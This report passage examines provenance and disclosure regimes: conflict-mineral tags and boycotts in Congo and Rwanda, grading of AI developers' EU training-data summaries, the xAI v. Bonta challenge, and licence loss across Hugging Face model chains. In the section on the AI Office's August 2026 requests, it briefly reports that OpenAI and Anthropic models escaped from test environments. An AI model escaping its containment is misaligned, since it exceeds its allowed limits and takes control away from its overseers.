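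| Three Chinese smelters | Smelters | Deny any link; their checks follow the OECD guidance |
| Samsung | Makes capacitors | It reviewed its dealings with one of the Chinese smelters and had no concerns, citing the smelter's audit |
| Ericsson | Brand | The smelters had passed their audits; it will review the cases |
| Sony, Toyota | Brands | They have codes of conduct and checks for suppliers |
| Amazon, LG Display, Microsoft, Nvidia, Vodafone | Brands | None |

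Amazon and Ericsson later answered a follow-up request, but Apple, Honda, LG Display and Microsoft did not, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *DRC/Rwanda*.

Samsung and Ericsson both cited the audits whose reliability was in question. A false tag at the start of the supply chain can go undetected even when each company honestly reports that its supplier passed a check.

Public lists of smelters still helped investigators, who could compare them with customs records. That also gives companies a reason to stop publishing the lists. Apple named Ulba as a smelter in its supply chain for 2023, when Ulba bought coltan from a trader that the United States later sanctioned over conflict minerals. Apple no longer listed its smelters in its 2024 report to the SEC, and it didn't answer when Global Witness asked why.

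### When buyers leave

Buyers' withdrawal is a separate problem from false tags. In September 2010, two months after the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, President Joseph Kabila of Congo banned mining in three eastern provinces, saying he wanted to drive out criminal networks. He lifted the ban in March 2011. In April 2011 the electronics industry's audit programme began to expect smelters to prove that ore from the region was conflict-free. Hardly any Congolese mine could supply proof yet, so most international buyers stopped buying Congolese ore.

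The writer David Aronson heard from scores of miners and small traders in South Kivu who had lost an income of a few dollars a day, and he described their situation in *The New York Times* in August 2011. A pastor said that women were giving birth at home because they couldn't afford the clinic's fee of about $20, and parents were taking children out of school. In 2014 Sudarsan Raghavan reported in *The Washington Post* that some former miners had joined armed groups to survive. These accounts don't measure how many people suffered, but they are consistent with the statistical findings on lost jobs and infant deaths near 3T mines.

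The ban can explain why legal trade stopped for six months, but not why it stayed depressed after mining became legal again in March 2011. The boycott explains that better. Published disclosures can't have caused the boycott, because it began three years before the first filings. Buyers were reacting to a legal duty they expected and to their own industry's deadline, and it cost them less to stop buying from the region than to trace the minerals. Campaigners were already pressing electronics companies before 2010, so some buyers might have left without the law.

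Tags later let some mines sell to these buyers again. That access also made tags worth money to anyone with untagged ore to sell, which connects the boycott to the false tags.

#### Apple's withdrawal

In 2024 Apple told its suppliers that their smelters and refiners must suspend purchases of all four minerals from Congo and Rwanda. It told Global Witness that the conflict had escalated and that it was concerned industry certification schemes could no longer carry out the required checks.

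In December 2024 the Congolese government filed criminal complaints accusing Apple's subsidiaries in France and Belgium of using minerals pillaged from Congo and deceiving consumers about their supply chains. Apple disputed the claims and cited its instruction to suppliers. French prosecutors dropped the case in February 2025, while a Belgian investigating judge took up the other complaint.

The war explains the timing of Apple's decision better than the disclosure rule, which had not changed for years. Fear of litigation may also have contributed, because Congo's lawyers had sent Apple a formal warning in April 2024. The rule probably had an indirect influence, because a decade of reporting had given Apple a list of smelters to instruct and a reason to worry about what the audits missed.

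It isn't clear that the instruction worked. Smelters usually mix ores of different origins, and Apple didn't tell Global Witness how it can avoid coltan from Congo and Rwanda. The trade also continued after Taniobis, the smelter in Thailand, stopped buying from both countries at the end of 2023 and Ulba and Traxys followed. Rwanda's exports were 15% higher in 2025 than in 2024.

Global Witness now considers responsible sourcing of coltan from Rwanda "almost impossible". It wants companies to stop buying there until M23 leaves the Rubaya mines, unless they themselves check the ore's origin and grade before export. The withdrawal it proposes is more limited than the one in 2011, and the evidence of who profits is better. But Rwanda also mines its own coltan, and its miners would lose buyers just as the miners of South Kivu did.

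### The European rule for importers

The EU's 2017 regulation goes further than the American one. Since January 2021, it has required companies that import more than a set volume of the four minerals or their metals to investigate their suppliers, manage the risks they find and have an outside auditor check their work. It covers imports from anywhere in the world but doesn't apply to companies that import finished products, such as phones.

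The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)415* (2024) reviewed the regulation's results using research up to mid-2023. It found no effect in producing countries that could be attributed to the regulation. The researchers did fieldwork in Congo and Colombia and desk research on other countries. Few people they met in Congo had heard of the regulation, though many knew the OECD guidance and the American law. IPIS, the Belgian institute that maps the region's mines, and the peace organisation PAX also found no notable impact along supply chains in *The EU conflict minerals regulation* (2023). They attributed this partly to national authorities' lack of expertise and capacity.

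The duties had applied for only two and a half years when the research ended, and enforcement had barely begun. Only 12 of the 22 countries that sent in reports had planned or started checks on companies. Of 8,286 importers, 477 were above the volume thresholds. Those 477 are supposed to account for at least 95% of imports, so their small number isn't a loophole in itself.

Many importers belong to industry tracing or audit schemes. The review found that in most of the checks on these members, the importer couldn't tell the authorities which country its minerals came from, although the regulation requires it. American companies report the same problem in their filings, and regulating importers directly didn't solve it. By the time an importer buys metal from a foreign smelter, nobody can tell the origin from the material.

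The EU has since made it easier to rely on these schemes. In October 2025 the Commission recognised RMAP, the audit that all eight smelters of Rwandan coltan had passed, as fully aligned with the regulation (European Commission, *First supply chain due diligence scheme recognised under Conflict Minerals Regulation*, 2025). Importers can now use it to demonstrate compliance, though Linklaters' *EU formally recognises first supply chain due diligence scheme* notes that they keep their individual obligations. At the time of the review, the Commission's outside experts had not listed Rwanda as a high-risk area, even though the review mentioned reports of ore smuggled through the country.

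allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) summarises an Amnesty International briefing on conditions at Rubaya and at Lomera, a gold site in South Kivu that M23 also controls. Amnesty interviewed 26 people and analysed photos and videos. It documented the killing of 18 miners, ten of whom were beaten to death. Sixteen people described torture or ill-treatment by M23 fighters or guards working with them, and miners said that fighters had forced them to work underground for more than a week at a time. Neither M23 nor the Rwandan government responded. With so few interviews, the briefing can't show how common these abuses are, but it does show the kind of abuse a false tag can conceal.

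Amnesty wants every country and company to stop buying coltan and gold from Rwanda until the Rwandan government proves that it no longer receives trafficked minerals. *Trafic de minerais dans l'Est*, on a Congolese news site, reports that Amnesty put the same demand to the EU in December. Global Witness wants the EU to cancel its raw materials partnership with Rwanda.

The Commission's next review of the regulation is due in 2027. According to the tender for the supporting study, the European Commission's *Review of the Conflict Minerals Regulation (EU(2017)821)* (2026), it will concentrate on enforcement within the EU and on easing the burden on businesses. The study will rely on desk research and consultation with interested parties, so it is unlikely to establish whether the tags at the mines are genuine.

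## Audits of the training-data summaries AI developers publish

AI developers have now published enough training-data summaries for outsiders to check them in bulk, as GAO does with the minerals filings. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searches for the summaries that the EU requires and grades them. It began in January 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found no summaries from any of them. By December all six had published summaries, and most received a C or C+ for what they disclose and a C or D+ for how useful that information is to readers.

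### How the grading works

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the EU's official form into 242 questions. Some ask only whether the provider filled in a field, such as the one for its name. Others ask whether an answer is clear or a link leads to a relevant page. An assessor scores each question 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight for the question's importance.

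Each question tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the "transparency" score, which measures how well the provider supplies the information the form requires. Accessibility and comprehension make up the "usefulness" score, which measures whether readers can find the information, understand it and act on it.

The weights run from 1 to 25, so they strongly affect the score. AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* gives the example of two questions, one weighted 25 and the other 1. A provider that answers only the first gets 25 of the 26 marks, or 96%, and one that answers only the second gets 4%. Questions that don't apply aren't counted, so a developer that used no synthetic data loses no marks for leaving out the details.

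The grades run from A+ (95% or more) through A (90%), B+ (80%), B (75%), C+ (60%), C (50%), D+ (40%) and D (25%) to F. The Lab defines a C as documentation that "is not transparent and useful", with some major limitations, and a C+ as "somewhat transparent and useful".

#### Apertus and Phi-4

The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models got the highest marks of the five documents in the original study. The lowest went to a file Microsoft posted with its Phi-4 model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The table shows the marks for each part of the form, with a dash where no question applied.

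| Part of the form | Apertus: transparency | Apertus: usefulness | Phi-4: transparency | Phi-4: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document itself | 87% | 84% | 87% | 82% |
| General information | 75% | 94% | 71% | 100% |
| Public datasets | 100% | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| Private datasets | 100% | – | 54% | – |
| Crawled data | 100% | – | 0% | 0% |
| User data | 100% | – | 0% | – |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% | – | 9% | 0% |
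| Data processing | 100% | 100% | 52% | 0% |
| Overall | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The two documents score about the same in the first two rows, which cover details such as the file format and the names of the provider and the model. Their scores differ on the questions about data. Asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". It left out the section on user data. The Swiss team filled in every field and lost a few marks for adding irrelevant material.

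This comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft, because Phi-4 came out in December 2024 and its summary isn't due until August 2027. Microsoft titled the file "Data Summary" but didn't present it as the EU document. Blankvoort and colleagues graded it because its structure resembled the official form and a reader looking for the EU summary would probably mistake this file for it.

#### What earns a high grade

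Apertus got full marks in four rows where the Swiss team had few questions to answer, because it could mark those sections as not applicable. Bria AI, an image-model company that also scored well, trained only on licensed data, and the form asks very little about that kind of data. A company that crawls the web, buys licences, uses its customers' chats and generates synthetic data has to answer far more questions and can lose marks on any of them.

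The grade therefore reflects how simple a developer's data is as well as how candid the developer is. Having more complex data doesn't excuse a large lab for leaving fields blank. SpeakLeash, a Polish open-source project, did have crawled data to describe for its Bielik model, and scored 84% for transparency on that section, though only 51% for usefulness.

The grades also depend on the judgement of a small team. One evaluator scored each document and another checked the scores, and they recorded no disagreement. But the checker could see the first evaluator's marks, so their agreement is weak evidence that a separate team would reach the same grade. The researchers chose the weights themselves and acknowledge that no rightsholders, privacy regulators or developers helped to validate the method. They asked four providers to discuss their results. Only the Apertus team replied, confirming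 the problems and promising to take them into account. The Lab has since given the summary for Apertus v1.5 a B+ for transparency, lower than the original's A.

### Before and after 2 August 2026

The legal duty applied for a year before the AI Office could impose fines, which allows a rough comparison between that year and the months since.

Four months into that year, the think tank Open Future looked at new models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes everything the three companies had published about the training data, one short passage each. OpenAI's passage on GPT-5 was a single sentence that mentioned public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. OpenAI and Google had written much the same about earlier models, so the new duty had made no visible difference to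 their documents. All three companies had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which committed them to publishing the summary.

| Date | Summaries found | Summaries graded | Models the Lab thinks lack one |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 38 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 64 | 46 |

The August figures come from AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the December figures come from its running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. The five documents in January came from five providers and the 80 in December came from 28, so the rise partly reflects more companies publishing.

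However, the share of models with a summary hasn't risen. In August the Lab had found 39 summaries and 20 models without one, so about 66% of the total had been documented. In December the figure was 63%. Developers kept releasing models, and the Lab may also have become better at finding models without summaries. Neither list is complete. Both omit GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the duty began, and all models from Alibaba and Moonshot, two of China's leading developers.

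#### Grades of the larger developers

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models on the missing list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1 | C+ | C+ | 1 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C (one C+) | D+ | 6 |
| ByteDance | 4 | C | D+ (one D) | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | C+ (one D) | C to F | 1 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
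| xAI | 2 | C and C+ | C | 0 |

Thirteen of the 64 graded summaries got a B+ or better for transparency. They came from smaller companies, open-source projects and public bodies, including Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs and the French start-up Pleias, which got the only pair of A+ grades. NVIDIA did best among the big technology companies, with a B for its Nemotron 3 models.

Chinese developers changed the most after August. The Lab had found only one Chinese summary by then, from MiniMax, but by December there were eight, from MiniMax, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. MiniMax and Tencent got the same grades as Google, while DeepSeek's summary for its V4 model got a D+ on both measures.

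#### What else could explain the rise

The increase began before the AI Office had used its powers. If the threat of fines prompted the 39 summaries the Lab had found by 7 August, most were a response to the approaching date.

Help from the regulator could also have contributed. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office spent the year before enforcement in technical discussions with providers about how to comply. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. Companies that needed time to work out what the form required would have finished at about the same date with or without fines.

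Open Future suggested in December 2025 that the large developers were each waiting for another to publish the first compliant summary. If so, one developer's publication could have prompted the others to publish. Signing the Code of Practice probably matters less, because OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed it and still published nothing for months, while xAI had refused to sign the chapter on transparency but had a summary for Grok by August.

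Some of the increase may come from better searching. The researchers found several companies' summaries almost by accident, on pages that a simple search didn't turn up, so they could have missed some in January. They probably didn't miss many from the leading labs. When Euractiv, a news site that covers EU policy, asked about the missing summaries that month, Google and OpenAI didn't point to one but said they were working to understand the requirements.

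Part of the increase also has little to do with the current duty. Microsoft accounts for 20 of the 80 summaries, and most of the 12 that the Lab hasn't graded yet describe models released before August 2025, some as early as 2023, so those summaries aren't due yet.

Even so, the six leading labs published almost nothing during the year the law applied without penalties, and all of them had published something within months of the penalties starting. Nobody can say how much of this the fines caused, because there is no comparable group of developers outside the law, but the timing is hard to explain without them.

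### What the summaries leave out

As of 7 August, the Lab had found no provider that named the specific websites it crawled, although the form calls for the top 10% of domains. This omission matters more than the others to people with something at stake. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments to train Claude, and the Lab found no information about crawled domains in Anthropic's summary.

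The form's wording may be part of the problem. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether developers should rank domains separately for text, images and so on, or all together, and how to measure the size of each. He warned that the vagueness could encourage companies to disclose less. This uncertainty could explain differences between two companies' lists, but it doesn't explain why there are no lists.

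Open Future has another explanation. It believes the major developers all train on nearly the same material, everything they can get from the public web, and that complete summaries would make this impossible to ignore. If it's right, the lists would contain few trade secrets, because competitors' lists would be much the same.

Most providers also say that they used Common Crawl, a free public copy of much of the web, but not which release. If the bicycle forum blocked Common Crawl's crawler in 2023, only earlier releases could contain its pages, so the forum's owner would need the release date to know whether the AI company downloaded them. Mistral and some others don't name their own crawlers either, so website owners can't block those crawlers or find them in their sites' records.

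Other answers are too vague to commit the company to anything. Anthropic writes that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft writes that it "may" use a particular method to filter illegal content. Readers can't tell from either statement what the company actually did for the model being described. xAI's section on removing illegal content doesn't mention child sexual abuse material.

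#### Which models a summary covers

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. It published a summary only for Luna, and the Lab still listed the summaries for Sol and Terra as missing in December.

OpenAI could have a legitimate reason for this. If it made Sol by modifying Luna, it may not have to describe the same data twice, unless the two differ so much that they count as separate models. But OpenAI could also have built Sol from a different base model, or built both from a third. The public can't tell, so it doesn't know whether Luna's summary describes the data behind Sol. The Lab leans towards treating them as separate models because it considers both powerful enough to pose systemic risks under the Act.

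Google publishes one training-data summary for a whole family of models, even when it trained them in significantly different ways. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for individual models, and these often show important differences within a family. However, the Lab found Anthropic's summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 but not for 4.1, 4.5 or 4.6.

Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* had warned of a related problem when the form came out. A developer might present a new release, such as a version "4.5", as an update to an older model and claim the older model's later deadline. Outsiders could not easily challenge that claim, because they would need the lineage information that the summary is supposed to supply.

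### What the AI Office has asked for

Some accounts of the AI Office's first formal requests, made on 24 August 2026, describe only questions about security. For example, Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that the Office asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind how they test and contain their models, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments in July.

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. More than 30 companies, which Virkkunen didn't name, received requests about how they comply with EU copyright rules. A company that ignores a request gets another, and can then be fined for not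 answering.

This could help explain the new Chinese summaries, since most of China's large developers had published nothing when the requests went out. It could also help explain the many Cs. By Virkkunen's description, the Office pursued companies that had published no form or hadn't replied, and she didn't mention companies whose forms were vague. That gives developers a good reason to publish something but much less reason to list domains.

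The Office knew about the vague summaries by then. It had commented, as had providers, in Euractiv's 7 August article on the Lab's findings, "AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures". The Lab says the Office is now investigating whether the summaries comply. Security seems to have attracted more attention since. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the escaped models as the first test of enforcement, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's work on the Act.

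Crawlers may get more scrutiny through the Code of Practice. Maiziere (2026) reports in *Dispatch from Brussels* that, at a meeting on 17 July, the Office discussed with the code's signatories a commitment to publish which crawlers they use and how these respond to websites' instructions. Signatories must also notify rightsholders automatically when this information changes. A publisher could use the information to keep its pages out of future models, but wouldn't learn from it what earlier crawls had taken.

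### California's statements and *xAI v. Bonta*

California has no official form for AB 2013 disclosures, so developers decide how to answer the law's twelve questions. OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted statements by January 2026. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls both high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so". According to Popular AI, an illustrator who wanted to know whether Grok had learned from a particular drawing would get, at best, the name of a dataset and a range of collection dates.

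xAI, which makes Grok, went to court instead. It sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, and made two constitutional arguments.

#### The trade-secret claim

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation, and the US Supreme Court has recognised that a trade secret can be property. xAI argues that forced publication takes its secrets outright or, alternatively, that it upsets the expectations on which the company invested. The timing helps xAI's case because AB 2013 became law only in September 2024 but covers models released since the start of 2022, so a developer could have assembled its data with no reason to expect that it would have to describe it.

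AB 2013 may not require xAI to reveal anything valuable, which makes its claim harder to support. If the attorney general accepts statements as general as OpenAI's, xAI can comply with a similar one and keep its secrets. It would then have to show that its own statement would give away more than its competitors' statements do. If the state demands less, xAI's claim becomes weaker, but the public also learns less from the law.

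xAI has also published summaries in Europe, where the form asks for more detail than AB 2013 on several points. That makes it harder to argue that a high-level description would destroy the value of its data. xAI could reply that its European summaries, with grades of C and C+ for transparency, don't contain the details it wants to protect.

California's SB 53, a safety law for AI developers, avoids much of this dispute by letting companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. A similar clause in AB 2013 would make that law easier to defend in court, but developers could use it to justify leaving out almost anything.

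#### The speech claim

Under the First Amendment, the government can usually make a business disclose "purely factual and non-controversial information", and courts apply a lenient test from a Supreme Court case called *Zauderer*. xAI gives several reasons why that test shouldn't apply:

- AB 2013 exempts systems for security and defence, so it treats speech differently according to its content. Sokhansanj finds this weak, because the exemptions don't favour any viewpoint.
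- Legislators were partly worried about bias in AI, which is a controversial subject. But the law asks about the sources and characteristics of data and doesn't require a developer to report on bias.
- Courts should limit *Zauderer* to advertising that could deceive consumers, or to speech that proposes a sale.

The last of these arguments would have the widest effect if the courts accepted it, because companies could challenge many financial, environmental and health disclosures on the same grounds. Sokhansanj thinks xAI aimed its speech arguments at the appeal courts rather than the trial judge.

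After the trial judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California's lawyers told the court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The appeal was still undecided in late November. It concerns only whether California may enforce the law against xAI while the case continues.

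On 9 November, nine days before it heard xAI's appeal, the Ninth Circuit ruled on another of California's disclosure laws. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the state can make companies disclose greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but that the court temporarily blocked requirements to disclose indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks. If the judges in xAI's case make a similar distinction, AB 2013 has a fair chance of surviving, because most of it requires a developer to disclose its own past conduct.

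### What voluntary pressure achieved

Before either law applied, researchers led from Stanford University had tried to shame developers into disclosing more. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. The average score rose from 37 in the first round, in October 2023, to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers invited companies to submit reports about themselves. By December 2025 it had fallen to about 40, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

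The fall overstates how much companies changed, because in the 2025 round the researchers introduced new questions and scored several developers for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Even so, there is no sign of lasting progress across the three rounds. The largest American labs ranked in the middle, and the researchers suggest that this suits them, since a middling score causes little embarrassment and they would gain little from the top score.

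IBM came first in the 2025 public ranking with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The Lab's tracker shows that xAI has published summaries for two models, but lists summaries for four of IBM's Granite models as missing. IBM may well disclose the same facts in its technical papers. Still, the contrast suggests that the legal duty led at least one company to publish summaries when a public ranking hadn't, and that a company can be open about its data without filling in the EU's form.

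### What a summary costs to produce

Spending on disclosure is much less well documented for AI developers than for companies under the minerals rule, and the best evidence on AI developers is indirect. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams of researchers and open-source developers can publish a good summary "without being overburdened", well-funded labs can too.

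That seems right, but the researchers inferred it from the finished documents and didn't measure how long they took to write. Small teams also tend to have simpler data. A project that trained on ten public datasets can list them in an afternoon, while a company with a crawler, hundreds of licences and several products that collect user data may have to gather records from many departments. Some smaller companies also have models without summaries, including the Italian firm Almawave, which has three. Bria, which got an A+ for usefulness on two summaries, has none for its newer FIBO 1.5.

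Producing a training-data summary is probably cheap for any company that kept good records during training. Reconstructing missing records afterwards could cost a lot more. For a large developer, the risk of lawsuits is probably a more serious concern than either expense.

### Whether the summaries are true

The Lab scores summaries on six qualities, including "correctness", but its researchers don't check the answers against the data. They assume an answer is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it, and plan to lower the mark if the answer later proves false. A developer could therefore get an A despite leaving out a collection of pirated books, if it filled in the rest of the form well.

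An incomplete list of training data can look complete to readers who have no other evidence to check it against. In a copyright lawsuit against Meta, publishers pointed out that the company had identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. At a hearing in September 2026, the judge said the likelihood of Meta having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Because Meta made the disclosure in a lawsuit, the publishers can demand documents and question witnesses, which readers of a public summary cannot do.

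The grades also don't measure whether developers have changed how they get their data. A company could raise its grade from a D to an A by describing the same scraped books more clearly, while one that replaced its scraped books with licensed ones could still get a C. The 80 summaries are good evidence only that the EU can get developers to publish these documents.

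## Repository studies: whether origin records survive copying and fine-tuning

A company that builds on someone else's model or dataset can describe where it came from only as well as the accompanying record does. For openly shared models, that record is usually on Hugging Face, which hosted about 1.9 million models by August 2025. Researchers who traced these records from datasets through models to finished applications found that most models' records don't name their training data, and that licence restrictions are seldom still visible in the application.

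### Who writes the record

A model on Hugging Face can have a model card, a text file that describes the model, its intended uses and its training. The top of the file holds labels that software can read. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, separate labels give the base model, the training datasets and the licence. Datasets have similar cards.

The uploader fills in the labels by hand or lets the uploading software do it. The documentation describes no check that an entry is true, and Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says a developer can publish a model without any card. Other users can suggest corrections. In davanstrien's *Add base_model metadata*, for example, a Hugging Face employee proposed the base-model label for another user's model, and that user accepted it.

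Cybersecurity agencies want a more formal record called a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. Software companies already use such lists to find which of their products contain a faulty part. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have extensions for AI models and datasets, and volunteers at OWASP, a software-security organisation, are exploring free tools for producing the lists.

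In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidelines on the minimum information that a bill of materials for AI should contain. The minimum includes each model's producer, licence and lineage, meaning any earlier model that the developer fine-tuned or distilled. The guidelines are voluntary, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects them to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

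Whoever writes the list adds a digital signature, which proves who wrote it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the first entry was true. The list should also include a hash, a short code computed from the model's files. A hash identifies an exact copy, but it can't connect a fine-tuned model to its base model because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash.

### How many models have one

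In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the labels of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. They found that 7.1% named a training dataset and 29.6% named a base model. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025) cites an earlier count of 159,132 models, in which 14% identified their datasets. The share has halved, although the number of models that name their data has grown from about 22,000 to 137,000.

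These percentages make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A model trained from scratch has no base model to name, and many uploads are probably experiments that nobody else uses. More than nine in ten of the models had no "likes".

### Wrong licences on datasets

A label can also be wrong. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning language models. Working with legal experts, they looked for the licence that each dataset's creators had chosen. They sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial, non-commercial or only academic use, and compared the results with the labels on three websites. The last column of this table is calculated from their counts.

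| Website | Datasets with no licence stated | Datasets with a licence stated | Stated licences in the right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,339 (72%) | 519 | 67% |
| Hugging Face | 1,289 (69%) | 569 | 46% |
| Papers with Code | 1,299 (70%) | 559 | 86% |

More than half of the licences stated on Hugging Face were wrong by this test. The label allowed commercial use in 164 cases where the auditors could find no licence from the authors, and in another 122 where the authors had restricted such use. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data.

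The auditors found much of the missing information in papers and project pages, which reduced the share of datasets without a licence from about 70% to 30%. Dataset makers were also getting better at stating their terms, and only 12% of the datasets released in 2023 had no licence, compared with at least half in most earlier years. But a developer who relied on the hosting site wouldn't have seen most of this licence information.

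### Model families

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg used the base-model labels of 1.86 million Hugging Face models to draw family trees. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants in a tree of five generations. The trees leave out any fine-tune whose uploader didn't name its parent, so real families are larger.

Parent and child models had different licences in 15% of 320,065 pairs. If that rate held in every generation, only about half of models would still have the original licence after four generations. Most changes were from restrictive licences towards permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement. When a derived model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms.

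A parent model's card is also about twice as long as its child's on average, and about 30% of derived models have cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". A short card may refer readers to the parent's, so the missing information isn't necessarily lost. But a reader who wants to know about a model's training data may have to go back several generations, which is possible only if every uploader along the way named the parent.

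Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness would explain the pattern just as well, because an uploader who keeps the defaults or picks their usual licence would produce the same labels as one who deliberately ignored the parent's terms.

### One restriction through three links

An earlier study by the same group at Queen's University in Canada followed licences through to finished software. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected data on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models. They searched GitHub for Python programs that used the more popular models, checking that each program loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. They found such programs in 136,375 repositories.

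Among models trained on datasets with a non-commercial licence, 20.7% also had a non-commercial licence. Among applications that used models with a non-commercial licence, 6.7% had one. Permissive licences were kept much more often, in 82.8% of cases from dataset to model and 91.9% from model to application.

These rates and the 2023 audit give a rough idea of how often a restriction would reach the end of a chain. Of the 352 datasets that the auditors classed as non-commercial, Hugging Face labelled 87 (24.7%) as non-commercial or academic-only. The table starts with 1,000 datasets whose authors forbid commercial use and follows one model and one application from each.

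| Link | Share that still shows the restriction | Chains left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' licence to Hugging Face label | 24.7% | 247 |
| Dataset to model | 20.7% | 51 |
| Model to application | 6.7% | 3 |

Even if every dataset had started with the right label, only about 14 of the 1,000 applications would show the restriction.

The calculation is approximate because it multiplies rates from different samples and years and assumes that losses at one link don't affect the next. It may also overstate the loss, because the auditors counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, which an uploader might not think to list. Jewitt and colleagues also put non-commercial licences with extra conditions in separate categories, so a switch between two such licences could count as a loss even though the restriction survived. But the estimate would have to be off by a factor of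 more than 100 for half of the restrictions to reach the application.

Losing a label doesn't necessarily breach the licence. An application's licence covers the application's own code, and the developer may state the model's terms elsewhere. It is also unclear whether a dataset's licence applies to models trained on it.

#### How many licences conflict

Estimates of actual conflicts between licences depend heavily on the rules researchers apply. Jewitt and colleagues found conflicts in 17.5% of links from datasets to models and 35.5% of links from models to applications. Applying a compatibility table from the EU's licensing tool to the same links gives 12.1% and 3.2%, respectively.

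Jewitt and colleagues found that 85% of the conflicts at the second link involve permissively licensed applications built on models with licences written specially for AI, such as Gemma's. They read these licences as requiring applications to include the original terms. Without these cases, the conflict rate at that link would be about 5%.

### Missing notices

The permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD let anyone reuse a work, but whoever redistributes it must keep the licence text and the copyright notice. The notice names who made the work, so it is a simple record of origin.

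In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues looked for both items in chains where the dataset, model and application all had one of these licences. They found both in 2.3% of the 1,015 datasets, 3.2% of the 4,077 models and 74.2% of the 16,408 applications. Large organisations did no better than individuals. Only seven of the 462 models and datasets from the 15 most-followed verified organisations had both.

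The researchers then took the few datasets and models with complete notices and checked whether those notices appeared in the models and applications built on them. Model developers kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases, and application developers kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104. The search looked for the notice's exact words, ignoring punctuation and capitals, so a developer who credited the source in other words would count as having dropped it. Even so, the low rates suggest that a complete notice is not enough to make developers pass it on.

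The websites may explain the difference between applications and models. Developers on GitHub, which hosts the applications, customarily put the full licence in its own file, while those on Hugging Face usually choose a licence label for the model's card and leave out the text. But the people who write applications may also differ from those who train models, so the comparison doesn't prove that the design of the websites is the cause.

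### Whether anyone reads the cards

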